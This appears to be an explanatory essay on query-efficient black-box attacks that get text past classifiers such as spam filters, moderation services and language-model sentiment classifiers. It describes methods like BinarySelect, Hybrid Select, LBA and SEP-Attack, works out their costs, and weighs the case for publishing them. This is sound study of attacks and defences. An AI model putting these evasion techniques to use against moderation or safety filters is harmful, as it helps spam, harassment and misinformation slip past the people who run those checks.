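# Query-efficient attacks on text classifiers: misuse, defence and the case for publishing them

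## What is a query-efficient attack on a text classifier, and why does it raise a question of misuse?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category. The most familiar one is the spam filter, which separates spam from legitimate mail, largely by the words in each message. Social networks and forums use classifiers to find abusive posts, which they then hide or pass to a human moderator. Other classifiers detect false or fraudulent content, such as fake product reviews and scam messages. In all these uses, somebody gains when the classifier makes a mistake and so has a reason to look for wordings that it misclassifies.

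An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered so that a classifier labels it differently, while a human reader still takes it to mean the same. For example, an imaginary classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might label "A tedious film about two brothers and their boat" negative with 94% confidence. Changing "tedious" to "wearisome" leaves the meaning the same to a human reader, but the classifier's confidence in "negative" drops to 45% and it labels the review positive. This happens because the classifier learned from old reviews in which "tedious" appeared thousands of times, nearly always in negative reviews, while "wearisome" hardly appeared at all. Without "tedious", the label depends mostly on the words about brothers and a boat, which appeared slightly more often in positive reviews than in negative ones.

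A query-efficient attack is a method for finding such a change while submitting few trial texts to the classifier.

Researchers do not always check whether an altered text still reads the same to a person. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, compared original and altered texts using an automatic similarity score, and they list the lack of human validation as a limitation. Their attacks typically changed at least a quarter of the words in short news items, so some of those items probably no longer read the same.

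### What the attacker sees, and how to count

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the classifier's weights (the numbers learned in training) and calculate which words most affect its output. Outsiders rarely have such access to a filter on somebody else's server. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. Each text the attacker submits to see the output is called a query.

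An attacker learns more from each query in the soft-label setting, where the classifier returns confidence scores like the 94% above, than in the hard-label setting, where it returns only the final category. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, assume that scores are available, as does much of this literature, and mention that some researchers prefer the name "grey-box" for that reason. The assumption is generous for email, where someone who sends a test message to their own account learns only whether it landed in the inbox or the junk folder.

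The query budget is the largest number of queries an attack may spend on one text. The attack success rate is the share of texts first classified correctly that the attack gets misclassified:

attack success rate = (accuracy before the attack − accuracy after it) / accuracy before the attack

In one of Ghosh and Rusert's experiments, a standard word-by-word attack on Yelp reviews cut the accuracy of a classifier built on the language model BERT from 99.5% to 47.2%, a success rate of about 53%. The attack could change at most 15 words per review. It used 222 queries on average, or 150 counting only the reviews on which it succeeded. This difference matters when comparing papers, because Belde and colleagues base their main comparisons on the average over successes alone.

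An attacker can also use a transfer attack, which needs few or no queries to the target model. They prepare the altered text on their own model, which they can query as often as their computing time allows, and then use it on the target.

### Why words cost queries

An attacker can brighten one pixel of an image by a fraction of a percent, see which way the score moves, and keep going in that direction. Words can't be adjusted gradually like this, because there is no halfway point between "tedious" and "wearisome". Knowing the effect of one synonym is also little help in predicting the effect of the next. Without the model's weights, the attacker has to try a change and watch the output.

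Trying everything is hopeless even for the sentence about the boat. If each of its nine words had five possible substitutes, there would be 6⁹ versions, or about ten million. Most black-box attacks therefore work in two stages. They first look for the word that matters most, by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the score falls. If *f*(*X*) is the classifier's confidence in the correct category for the text *X*, the importance of word *i* is

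Δᵢ = *f*(*X*) − *f*(*X* without word *i*)

Ranking the words in the boat sentence takes nine queries, and "tedious" comes first. The attack then tries synonyms for that word, using one query for each. If none of them changes the classifier's label, the attack keeps the synonym that came closest and moves to the next word on the list.

So a text of *n* words takes *n* queries before the attacker has changed anything. Belde and colleagues measured the total number of queries on two sets of film reviews, using a classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. One-sentence reviews of about 20 words took 50 queries per successful attack, and reviews of about 215 words took 425. Their own search methods reduced these to 37 and 362 at best.

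All this requires access to the classifier's scores. If the classifier returns only hard labels, the deletion test is mostly uninformative, because removing one word from a review of more than a few words usually leaves the label unchanged. An attacker who sees only labels needs another way to tell which changes are useful.

### From spam filters to query counts

The idea of searching for a classifier's weaknesses through its outputs predates these language models. In the early 2000s, many spam filters were Bayesian. They counted how often each word occurred in a user's spam and legitimate mail, and combined the counts into the probability that a new message was spam. Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words. Graham-Cumming (2006) observed in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that vendors of Bayesian filters said this didn't work, while vendors of rival products said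 it did.

In 2002 Paul Graham, the programmer who popularised Bayesian filtering, gave the best reason to think that spammers could not get past a filter by choosing the right words. He argued that those words include the names of the recipient's friends and the terms of the recipient's trade, which differ from person to person and which a spammer has no way of finding out.

At the MIT Spam Conference on 16 January 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, presented a way to find words that would get spam past a filter. He put the slides back online in 2023. When he added random words without feedback, only 0.04% of the padded messages arrived. He then included a remote image in each message so that he could tell whether it got through, and used the results to train a second filter to recognise which words had helped. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user,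 he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. Within three weeks of the talk, a BBC report and Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) had brought the trick to a general audience.

Graham-Cumming himself called the attack impractical. The words it found suited only one person's filter. At 10,000 test messages per filter, a spammer with a million addresses, each with its own filter, would have needed to send ten billion. Mail programs could also cut off the feedback by refusing to load remote images. Still, Graham's argument had relied on spammers not knowing which words would get past a filter, and the attack showed that they could find out with 10,000 queries.

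That raises the general question of how many queries it takes to beat a given kind of filter. Lowd and Meek (2005) made the question precise in *Adversarial Learning*. Earlier theory had assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier. Their attacker starts with one spam message and one legitimate message and may submit any text, but learns only whether the filter labels it "spam" or "not spam", which is now called the hard-label setting. The attacker wants a message that gets through the filter and differs as little as possible from the ideal sales pitch. In the simplest version, the difference is the number of words added or removed.

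A kind of classifier counts as easy to evade if the attacker can always find such a message with a polynomial number of queries. "Polynomial" means that the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which here covers the number of features the filter tracks, the size of the classifier and the size of the two starting messages. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that resists evasion by letting through exactly two messages. An attacker who holds one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of candidates, but such a classifier would be useless as a spam filter. Most spam filters in use at the time were linear, meaning that they added up a weight for each word and compared the sum with a threshold. For linear filters that record only whether each word is present, Lowd and Meek proved that polynomially many queries are enough to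 find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

A polynomial number of queries can still be large. Lowd and Meek ran the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other a maximum entropy filter, which is also linear but sets its weights by a different rule. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median run took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With only the 1,000 most common words, it took 25,000 and 10,000. These medians exclude the runs (16% for one filter, 28% for the other) in which the attacker never found a starting point. Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they said that domain knowledge could cut the number of queries significantly.

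Lowd and Meek did that themselves the same year in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, which looked for a list of "good" words that a spammer could add to any message. The table shows how many words were needed to get half of the blocked spam past each filter, and how many queries were used to find them.

| How the attacker picks words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public texts | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
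| Takes the first good words found | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Searches for the best good words | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

Finding the best words instead of the first good ones took 16 to 20 times as many queries and roughly halved the list of words. Whether the shorter list justifies the extra queries depends on the scale of the spammer's business. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

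The row without queries describes a forerunner of the transfer attack, in which the attacker estimates the filter's weights from public news text and public spam, without querying the filter. Its figures slightly favour the attacker because they use the best source for each filter, Reuters articles for the 112 words and discussion-group posts for the 149. An attacker who had used Reuters articles against the maximum entropy filter would have needed 735 words instead of 149.

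The 3,083 queries used in 2005 produced a word list that works on message after message until the filter changes, whereas the 50 queries used in 2025 altered a single film review, and the next review would need another 50 or so. The two figures therefore don't show that attacks have become sixty times more efficient.

The only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. After they retrained both filters on messages containing the good words, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. This preliminary test used word lists of the same kind and did not include spammers searching for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can search.

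### One saving, two users

A method that needs fewer queries helps anyone limited by the number of queries they can make. Testing a classifier on 1,000 Yelp reviews, at the 222 queries per review that Ghosh and Rusert measured, means running the model 222,000 times. On a single graphics card, cutting the queries by a third cuts the waiting time by a third. A spammer with a few accounts on a mail service would also send a third fewer test messages, each of which gives the provider a chance to notice and close the account. This is the problem of dual use, in which the same research can serve both protection and harm. Ghosh and Rusert write that a malicious user could build their algorithm into a system for harassing others, and Belde and colleagues mention bypassing security systems and spreading misinformation as possible misuses.

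Should they publish, then? The answer turns on two claims.

One concern is that attacks using fewer queries cost less, so people who could not afford to evade a classifier before now can. This could easily be false. Queries may never have been the main expense, or a spammer may do well enough by guessing, without any queries. A saving measured on a film-review classifier that returns confidence scores may also disappear on a live filter that reveals neither its scores nor its rules.

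The other claim is that publication helps defenders more than attackers, so the offence-defence balance favours defence. It usually rests on the awareness argument, that publishing an attack is justified because it alerts developers and users to a weakness. Lowd and Meek made a version of this argument in 2005, writing that learning the vulnerabilities of current classifiers "is the only way to fix them". Graham-Cumming wanted researchers to find working attacks, and the countermeasures, before spammers did. But an alert protects nobody until someone retrains a filter or closes a feedback channel. It also need not reach everyone at once. Under coordinated disclosure, researchers first tell those responsible for a vulnerable system and publish after an agreed time.

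One of the two claims can be true without the other. Publishing the attack does little harm if attackers gain nothing from needing fewer queries, even if no defender reads the paper. But if they gain a good deal, the case for publishing depends on defenders reading the paper and changing their filters before spammers start using the attack.

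## How do the methods save queries, and how much do they save?

A word-by-word attack has two stages. Selection finds the word that matters most, and replacement tries synonyms for it. Greedy selection finds that word by deleting every word in turn. Most methods save queries in only one stage, so their overall saving depends on how the queries are divided between the two stages.

The share of queries spent on finding important words, rather than trying synonyms, depends mainly on the length of the text. Ghosh and Rusert attacked ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on IMDB film reviews and on short news items from a collection called AG News. They allowed at most 15 changed words per text and took the synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. With greedy selection, the attack used 318 queries per review and 111 per news item. Deleting every word once to find the important ones took about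 231 of those queries for reviews and about 40 for news items, or nearly three quarters and just over a third of the totals. A faster way of finding important words can therefore save a lot of queries on a long text but fewer on a short one, where most queries go on synonyms.

### Searching by halves

Ghosh and Rusert's method, BinarySelect, searches for an influential word by repeatedly halving the text. The attacker submits the text without its first half, then without its second half, and notes which deletion lowers the classifier's confidence more. That half presumably contains the influential word, so the attacker splits it again and continues until one word is left. For example, the sentence "A tedious film about two brothers and their boat" can be split after the fourth word. Deleting "A tedious film about" lowers the classifier's confidence more than deleting the rest, the second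 round narrows the search to "A tedious", and the third finds "tedious". This takes six queries, two per round, while greedy selection takes nine.

Each round halves what remains, so a text of *n* words takes about log₂(*n*) rounds, and the first word costs

2 · log₂(*n*) queries

The average IMDB review has 215 words. Eight halvings, at two queries each, are enough for any text of up to 256 words, so the attacker should need about 16 queries instead of the 215 that greedy selection needs. Ghosh and Rusert measured an average of 17.2 queries on 1,000 reviews. The attacker also has to score the unaltered text once, which may explain most of the difference.

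Changing one word is rarely enough to fool the classifier on a long review, so the attacker usually has to find more. BinarySelect stores the score of every segment it has tested and resumes from the most promising one not yet fully searched. Finding two words takes 25.0 queries in total, and finding ten takes 57.0. Greedy selection takes 230.6 queries on the same reviews, but those queries rank every word, so finding the second or the tenth requires no more.

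This makes BinarySelect a poor choice when the attacker needs most of the words. The attacker must then test every word and every larger segment, which takes *n* + *n*/2 + *n*/4 + …, or nearly 2*n*, queries. For the average review that is about 430, twice as many as greedy selection.

Halving can also lead to the wrong word. Suppose one half of a negative review contains "tedious", the most negative word in the review, and "charming", while the other half contains four mildly negative words. Deleting the first half removes both "tedious" and the positive word that was offsetting it, so the classifier's confidence may hardly change and the search continues in the other half. Something like this seems to happen often. In 583 of the 1,000 IMDB reviews, the word that greedy selection ranked first was not among the first ten that BinarySelect found. On AG News this happened in 255 of 1,000 texts.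 Ten randomly chosen words would have missed it more often (921 and 647 times), so BinarySelect does better than chance.

Greedy selection can also be wrong, so the disagreement alone doesn't prove that BinarySelect picks worse words, but the attack results suggest that it does. On IMDB reviews with ALBERT and at most 15 changed words, BinarySelect cut the average number of queries by 46%, from 318 to 172. However, the classifier got 66.9% of the reviews right under this attack, compared with 51.8% under the greedy one. Its accuracy before any attack was 97.7%, so the attack's success rate fell from 47% to about 32%. Including queries spent on failed attempts, the number of queries per successful attack fell by only about a fifth.

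In their abstract, Ghosh and Rusert give a more favourable example, the attack on BERT with Yelp reviews, in which BinarySelect saved 32% of the queries and lost only five points of effectiveness. That is the smallest loss in their ten tests on long reviews with this limit of 15 words. In the other nine, the classifier kept 8 to 28 points more accuracy than under greedy selection. BinarySelect saved almost no queries on AG News. Both methods took 111 queries against ALBERT, and BinarySelect took two more than greedy selection against BERT.

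The limit on changed words greatly affects the comparison. The table shows the same attack on DistilBERT with IMDB reviews as the limit rises. "Accuracy left" is the share of reviews the classifier still gets right, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Words the attack may change | Greedy: queries | Greedy: accuracy left | BinarySelect: queries | BinarySelect: accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
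| 5 | 266 | 65.7% | 78 | 80.8% |
| 15 | 305 | 37.2% | 156 | 58.2% |
| 30 | 337 | 20.9% | 231 | 39.5% |
| 50 | 359 | 12.0% | 294 | 27.2% |
| No limit | 407 | 3.4% | 526 | 3.8% |

At any given limit on changed words, BinarySelect uses fewer queries than greedy selection but is a weaker attack; with no limit, it uses more queries. It can be the stronger attack for a similar number of queries if it is allowed to change more words. With 30 changed words allowed, BinarySelect takes 231 queries and leaves the classifier's accuracy at 39.5%, while greedy selection with five changed words takes 266 queries and leaves it at 65.7%. So an attacker who is limited to about 250 queries per review and doesn't mind changing more words does better with BinarySelect. Greedy selection is better for an attacker who wants nearly every review to fool the classifier.

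### Combining the two searches

If each method is better on some texts, an attacker could choose between them text by text. Ghosh and Rusert calculated how much this could save if the attacker knew in advance how many words each review would need. Using BinarySelect for reviews needing 30 or fewer and greedy selection for the others would take 341 queries per review, compared with 407 for greedy selection alone, and leave the classifier no more accurate. Real attackers don't know this number in advance, so Ghosh and Rusert tried to predict it from the classifier's confidence in the original text. The best version took 419 queries, slightly more than greedy selection alone.

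Hybrid Select, which Belde and colleagues published in 2025, avoids the prediction problem by switching methods within each text. The attacker splits the text into two, three or six segments, then splits the segment whose deletion lowers the score most. Once a segment is shorter than a tenth of the original text, or about 20 words for a 200-word review, the attacker switches to greedy selection and deletes its words one at a time. A variant makes the first split at sentence boundaries. Dynamic Select, from the same paper, sets the number of segments according to the length of the text, using a rule that the attacker works out beforehand on other texts.

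On long IMDB film reviews classified by DistilBERT, the sentence variant needed the 362 queries per review mentioned earlier, against 425 for greedy selection and 484 for BinarySelect. The attacks could change any number of words, and all three methods succeeded on 98 or 99% of the reviews. Belde and colleagues advertise a saving of up to 25.82% and illustrate it with the drop from 484 to 362, but that saving is relative to BinarySelect, which needed more queries than greedy selection in this test. Compared with greedy selection, which most published attacks use, the saving is about 15%. The sentence variant also changed slightly more of the words, 9% against 7% for greedy selection.

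Most of the improvement seems to come from the switch to single words. Splitting into three segments all the way down took 461 queries, and Dynamic Select without the switch took 456. This makes sense because an attacker who needs several words from the same short passage ends up testing nearly all of them, so the queries spent on halves and quarters of the passage are wasted.

The saving varies widely between classifiers. On IMDB reviews, it reached 28% (from 593 queries to 428) against a classifier built on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, but was only about 3% against DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and Llama 3, a language model from Meta. On Yelp reviews with GPT-2, every new variant took more queries than greedy selection. These figures somewhat overstate what an attacker could expect to save, because they use whichever of eight variants did best against each classifier.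 The best variant was not always the same, and an attacker would have to pick one before seeing the results.

### Reusing what the attacker already knows

Two earlier methods reduced the number of queries by getting part of the information from somewhere other than the target. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) ranked the words partly with their own model, whose attention mechanism gives each word a weight that reflects how much it contributes to the result. Since an attacker would not have the target's training data, they trained this model on Yelp reviews when the target classified IMDB reviews, and vice versa. Computing the weights required no queries to the target.

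They then estimated how much each word's synonyms could change the target's score. Submitting every synonym of every word would take many queries, so they first generated all the altered texts on their own machine and used locality-sensitive hashing to group those with nearly the same meaning. They submitted one text from each group, assuming the others would have about the same effect. Finally, they ranked each word by its attention weight multiplied by the largest fall in confidence among the texts submitted for it.

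Maheshwary and colleagues report 75% fewer queries on average, but that average includes comparisons with some extremely wasteful attacks, one of which used 81,351 queries per IMDB review against BERT. A fairer comparison is with attacks that also rank words and then replace them. On IMDB reviews with BERT, queries fell from 1,584 to 563 compared with PWWS, an attack from 2019. Compared with TextFooler, a widely used attack that ranks words by deleting them, they fell by about a third, from 1,130 to 750. In both cases the success rate fell by about one point or less.

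In the same paper, Maheshwary and colleagues also tried skipping the ranking and changing words in random order. This took 508 queries per IMDB review, fewer than the 563 of the full method, but it changed 13.3% of the words instead of 7.5% and succeeded on 90.5% of the reviews instead of 96.4%. The selection queries therefore mainly give the attacker a less damaged text and a few more successes. If nobody will look closely at the text, the best way to save selection queries may be to skip the ranking.

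*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) saves queries at the replacement stage, which earlier work on saving queries had not addressed. The attacker records every synonym tried and how far it lowered the score. When the same word appears in a later text, the attacker checks this record before submitting anything. By default, the synonyms are ranked by average effect, and the one 30% of the way down the list serves as a benchmark. The attacker then tries only the synonyms that have done significantly better than the benchmark in a statistical test.

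Using the record saved 32.6% of TextFooler's queries on average. On IMDB reviews with BERT, the number of queries fell from 694 to 502, and the classifier's accuracy under attack barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.7%. The saving was larger, at 40%, on one-sentence film reviews, whereas BinarySelect saved less on short texts, because most of the queries for a short text go on synonyms. The record is only useful to someone who attacks many texts, since it has to be filled during the first attacks. Lowd and Meek's spammer could similarly reuse a list of good words from one message to the next.

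### When the attacker sees only the label

All of these methods rely on small changes in the classifier's confidence, which an attacker who sees only the label can't observe. Hard-label attacks therefore usually start by replacing words with random synonyms until the label changes. This produces a badly mangled text that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker then repairs the text by restoring an original word or trying a better synonym, and submits each result to check that the classifier still gets it wrong.

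Older methods of this kind repair one position at a time and don't return to it, so a bad early choice can block a better combination later. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a search that can revisit any position the random start has changed. The idea comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a statistical method that explores a very large set of possibilities by trying random moves and accepting some more readily than others.

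At each step the attacker picks one of the changed positions at random and puts in a different synonym. Before submitting the new version, the attacker calculates how promising it is:

π(*x*′) = *A*(*x*′) · *Q*(*x*′)

Here *A* depends on how often a change at that position has gone together with a wrong label so far, which gives a rough substitute for the missing confidence scores. *Q* measures the quality of the text. Half of its weight goes to reducing the number of changed words, a quarter to similarity in meaning, and the rest to grammar and fluency. The chance of accepting the new version *x*′ in place of the current version *x* depends on

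α = min(1, [π(*x*′) · *g*(*x* | *x*′)] / [π(*x*) · *g*(*x*′ | *x*)])

where *g* is a correction based on how similar each version is in meaning to the original text. The attacker compares α with a random number and submits the new version only if α is larger. All of this happens on the attacker's own machine, so a rejected version costs no query. The random number lets a less promising version through now and then, which helps the search out of dead ends.

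Guo and colleagues tested LBA with fixed query budgets set around the average number of queries that TextFooler needs. For IMDB reviews that average was 733, and the budgets were 400, 700 and 1,000. Maheshwary and colleagues had counted 1,130 queries for TextFooler on IMDB reviews, and Lv and colleagues counted 694. The differences presumably come from the choice of synonyms and other settings. They are as large as many of the savings these papers report, so a query count from one paper is of little use for judging a method tested in another.

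With 400 queries per IMDB review against BERT, LBA and the four older hard-label methods each succeeded on 87.31% of the reviews. The figures are identical because Guo and colleagues gave all five methods the same random start. Once the start has changed the label, the attack counts as a success, and the remaining queries only improve the text. But LBA preserved more of the text, changing 4.21% of the words, or about nine in an average review, while the others changed between 14 and 23%, or about 30 to 49 words. Even with 1,000 queries, the best of the older methods changed 8.77%. Against an LSTM, an older type of neural network, LBA's lead had nearly disappeared at 1,000 queries (1.85% against 2.17%).

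Working without the scores was less of a handicap than one might expect. TextFooler, which uses them, succeeded on only 40% of the reviews with 400 queries and on 75% with 1,000. For an average review, it uses about half of the 400 queries to rank the words before it changes any. It must also stay close to the original meaning throughout, whereas a random start can depart from it by any amount, so the success rates are not quite comparable. When TextFooler succeeded within 400 queries, it changed 3.06% of the words, fewer than LBA.

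Large language models were harder to fool. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as a sentiment classifier. LBA succeeded on 71.7% of one-sentence film reviews in the MR collection with 50 queries per text, and on 50.7% of Yelp reviews with 200. It changed about a fifth of the words in both cases, while the older methods changed about a third. The paper gives the target's full name as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20", which looks like the name of a text-to-speech model, so it isn't certain which model was tested.

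An attack that changes a fifth of the words may well change the meaning too. In one sample text, a restaurant's "top notch" service became "top buttocks". Most readers would still recognise the review as positive, but they wouldn't think a person had written it carefully.

Guo and colleagues had ten volunteers judge whether altered film reviews were positive or negative, using 50 reviews from each of two collections for each attack. The volunteers recovered the original sentiment in 90.6% of cases for LBA's IMDB reviews and 70.4% for its short MR reviews. These rates were higher than for any of the other four methods, but nearly 30% of the judgements on the MR reviews still disagreed with the original label. If a reader takes the altered text to mean something else, the classifier may not have made a mistake.

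It is hard to say how much of that 30% is due to the attack, because the volunteers' results don't include the unaltered reviews. Short film reviews can be confusing even before they are altered. When Lv and colleagues ran a similar test on MR, their five judges agreed with the official label on only 72.3% of the original reviews and 65.2% of the altered ones. However, Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the texts. It labelled 91.5% of the original MR reviews correctly but only 66.2% of those that LBA had altered, while on IMDB its accuracy hardly changed (93.3% and 91.9%). This is weaker evidence than human judgement, because the same changes may mislead both a language model and the target. Still, both tests suggest more damage to short reviews, as one would expect when a single word often conveys the whole opinion.

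### Preparing the text elsewhere

Maheshwary and colleagues used their own model for part of the selection stage. In a transfer attack, the attacker does nearly all the work on their own models, but this rarely succeeds with a single model. When Lv and colleagues gave BERT IMDB reviews that they had altered to fool an LSTM, BERT's accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 81.7%.

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses four models at once. To attack BERT, for example, it prepares the text on two relatives of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, and on two older kinds of neural network. It adds up the four models' confidence scores and searches for changes that lower the total. Nobody knows beforehand which model most resembles the target, so it repeats the search with several weightings of the four, chosen to differ as much as possible. Each search first changes extra words, then undoes the least useful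 changes.

This leaves them with many altered texts, of which they submit at most ten to the target. To choose these, they swap a few more synonyms in each text and check whether the variants still fool the four models. A text that stops fooling them after one small swap probably depends on a quirk of those models and is unlikely to fool a different one. The attack succeeds if the target misclassifies any of the submitted texts, and it doesn't need the target's confidence scores.

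Against BERT, Liu and colleagues report success rates of 99.1% on IMDB reviews, 93.0% on Yelp reviews, 70.2% on MR and 58.8% on AG News. They compared this with six methods that search by querying the target, allowing each 100 queries per text, and the best reached 45.4% on IMDB. But 100 queries is a harsh limit for methods designed to use several hundred. Greedy selection would need 215 queries to rank the words of an average IMDB review, and TextFooler, which ranks words that way, succeeded on only 7.1%. The comparison shows how much an attacker can do with ten queries, but not that transfer beats a query-based attack with a reasonable budget.

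The attack also worked well outside the laboratory models, though on sentiment analysis rather than filtering. In a test on 100 Yelp reviews, its success rate was 75.3% against Google Cloud's sentiment service and 64.1% against Alibaba Cloud's. Against three language models (Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5), it succeeded on 64 to 73% of Yelp reviews and 32 to 42% of news items. Retraining BERT on adversarial examples from another attack reduced this attack's success rate from 58.8% to 33.3% on AG News, but only from 99.1% to 85.4% on IMDB.

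These results depend on having models that do the same job as the target, which are easy to get for film and restaurant reviews because public training data is plentiful. Liu and colleagues also judge the attack only by its success rate. Their limit on alterations is 0.15, which probably means 15% of the words, or about 32 words in an average IMDB review, whereas LBA changed about nine. Without a test on human readers, we can't know how many of the 99.1% still convey what the reviewer meant.

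The attack sends few queries to the target but needs a great deal of computing. Liu and colleagues list running times, presumably per text, of about 21 seconds for AG News and 245 seconds for Yelp, using data-centre graphics cards and the settings from the main tests.

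## When does a lower query count make an attack cheaper?

BinarySelect and its successors save queries on test collections of reviews and news items. The argument that they also put evasion within reach of more people needs three premises:

1. The number of queries is what limits the attacker.
2. The saving survives outside the test set, on the classifier that the attacker wants to get past.
3. The attacker has no cheaper way of getting past it.

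A lower query count doesn't make an attack much cheaper if queries are free or if the attacker spends far more on other things, such as accounts. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), which includes an attack on OpenAI's moderation service, reports the number of requests for that attack instead of a price, because in February 2024 OpenAI offered the service for free and only limited the rate of use. A more efficient method would have saved an attacker time, but no money.

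The saving can disappear when the real classifier returns less information than the test classifier did. BinarySelect, for example, saves nothing on a filter that returns only a label, and some classifiers don't even return that. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind published attacks, mentions detectors that look for malware inside a company's network. An attacker may learn that such a detector has caught their program only when the program stops sending signals, so each query takes as long as the attacker needs to notice that the signals have stopped.

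The cheapest alternative to an attack is to send the text unaltered. In the test on OpenAI's moderation service, 197 of the 574 texts passed this way. Anyone with a stock of interchangeable messages could have submitted each one once and kept those that passed, using about three queries per success. Attack success rates exclude texts that pass unaltered. A transfer attack with ten queries per text may also be cheaper, if the attacker has suitable models of their own.

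### Counting the failed attempts

Even if all three premises hold, the cost of an attack may fall by much less than the published saving suggests. Most papers report queries per text, but an attacker pays for every query until a text gets past the classifier, including those spent on failed attempts.

Suppose an attacker has many interchangeable messages and works through them until one passes. If the attack succeeds on a share *p* of the messages, it takes 1/*p* attempts on average to get one success. With an average of *q* queries per attempt,

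expected queries per success = *q* / *p*

Here *q* has to be the average over all attempted texts. Ghosh and Rusert list that average separately from the average over successes, so the formula can be applied to their results. These are three of their tests, with at most 15 changed words per text:

| Test | Greedy selection | BinarySelect | Saving per text | Saving per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
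| IMDB, ALBERT | 318 / 0.470 = 677 | 172 / 0.315 = 546 | 46% | 19% |
| Yelp, BERT | 222 / 0.526 = 422 | 150 / 0.471 = 318 | 32% | 25% |
| AG News, ALBERT | 111 / 0.532 = 209 | 111 / 0.512 = 217 | none | 4% loss |

The IMDB saving shrinks so much because BinarySelect fails more often, on about 2.2 reviews for each success, against 1.1 for greedy selection. A successful BinarySelect attack took 106 queries, but the overall average of 172 implies that a failed one took about 202. Four fifths of its queries therefore went to failed attacks.

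Among successful attacks alone, the average fell 61%, from 273 queries to 106. So the saving in the same experiment can be 61%, 46% or 19%, depending on how it is calculated. The 46% is the right figure for a researcher who wants to run an attack once on each of 1,000 reviews, since they don't have to make up for the failures. For an attacker whose messages are interchangeable, the right figure is 19%. The 61% would apply only to someone who knew in advance which reviews could be attacked successfully.

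The attacker can also choose how many words to change, and this choice matters more than the selection method. For ALBERT on IMDB, Ghosh and Rusert's results at other limits give the following costs:

| Words the attack may change | Greedy: queries per success | BinarySelect: queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,087 | 633 |
| 15 | 677 | 546 |
| 30 | 568 | 561 |
| 50 | 556 | 580 |
| No limit | 600 | 745 |

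With each method at its best setting, greedy selection needs 556 queries per success and BinarySelect needs 546, a difference of 2%. For BERT on Yelp, the figures are 366 and 318, a difference of 13%. BinarySelect also reaches its fewest queries per success with a limit of 15 changed words, while greedy selection needs a limit of 50, so the attacker gets a less altered text for about the same number of queries.

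All this assumes that the attacker doesn't mind which message gets through. Somebody who wants to post a particular accusation against a particular person can't move on to another text when the attack fails. With 15 changed words, BinarySelect fails on 68% of IMDB reviews and greedy selection on 53%. For this attacker, the extra failures may outweigh any reduction in queries.

### What the saving is worth

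The 677 and 546 queries from the IMDB test can be turned into costs under some invented assumptions:

- If the service charges one dollar per thousand queries, a success costs 68 cents with greedy selection and 55 cents with BinarySelect.
- If it accepts one query a second, a success takes about 11 minutes or 9 minutes.
- If it closes an account after 20 rejected posts, and rejects every query, a success uses up about 34 accounts or 28.

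An attack is worthwhile if a success is worth more to the attacker than it costs. At a dollar per thousand queries, BinarySelect lowers the cost of getting one message accepted from 68 cents to 55, so it makes the attack newly worthwhile only for people who value an accepted message between those amounts. Few people will take up spamming because they can save 13 cents, or two minutes at one query a second. But an attacker who needs a separate search for each of 100,000 messages would save about $13,000 in fees, or five months of querying at the same rate.

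Accounts are a more serious obstacle. The attacker has to create or buy each one, perhaps with a separate phone number, and opening dozens of them may attract attention. Needing six fewer accounts per success could make the attack worth the trouble.

A daily cap on queries can also make a modest reduction in queries decisive, but only if the cap falls within a narrow range. If a service allows 600 queries a day, the average successful attack fits into one day with BinarySelect but not with greedy selection. If it allows 10,000, the attack fits easily with either method. If it allows 50, the attack takes about 11 days with BinarySelect and 14 with greedy selection, so an attacker who gives up after a week would not finish with either.

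Query efficiency matters most when each account allows few queries, accounts are hard to replace and every message needs its own search. It matters much less when each query adds only a small fee or a short delay.

### Rejected queries cost more than accepted ones

In the example with accounts, the service rejects every query. In practice some pass, and those cost the attacker very little. A social network won't close an account for posting holiday pictures, but it may close one for repeated attempts to post pornography.

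Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that the usual query count is misleading for this reason. They call a query flagged if the classifier puts it in the category that the attacker wants to avoid, and they propose this measure of cost:

cost = *Q*(total) · *c*₀ + *Q*(flagged) · *c*(flagged)

Here *c*₀ is the small basic cost of any query, and *c*(flagged) is the additional cost of a flagged one. In their tests of hard-label attacks on image classifiers, at least half of the queries were flagged. For RayS, one of the most query-efficient attacks, 244 of 328 queries (74%) were flagged.

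Many of these flagged queries come from a search between two images. The attacker has the original, which the classifier flags, and a heavily altered version, which passes. The label changes somewhere between them, and the attacker wants to find that point because it gives the least altered image that still passes. The usual method is to test the midpoint, keep the half where the label changes, and repeat. If there are 1,000 steps between the images, this takes about ten queries, and around five of them are flagged.

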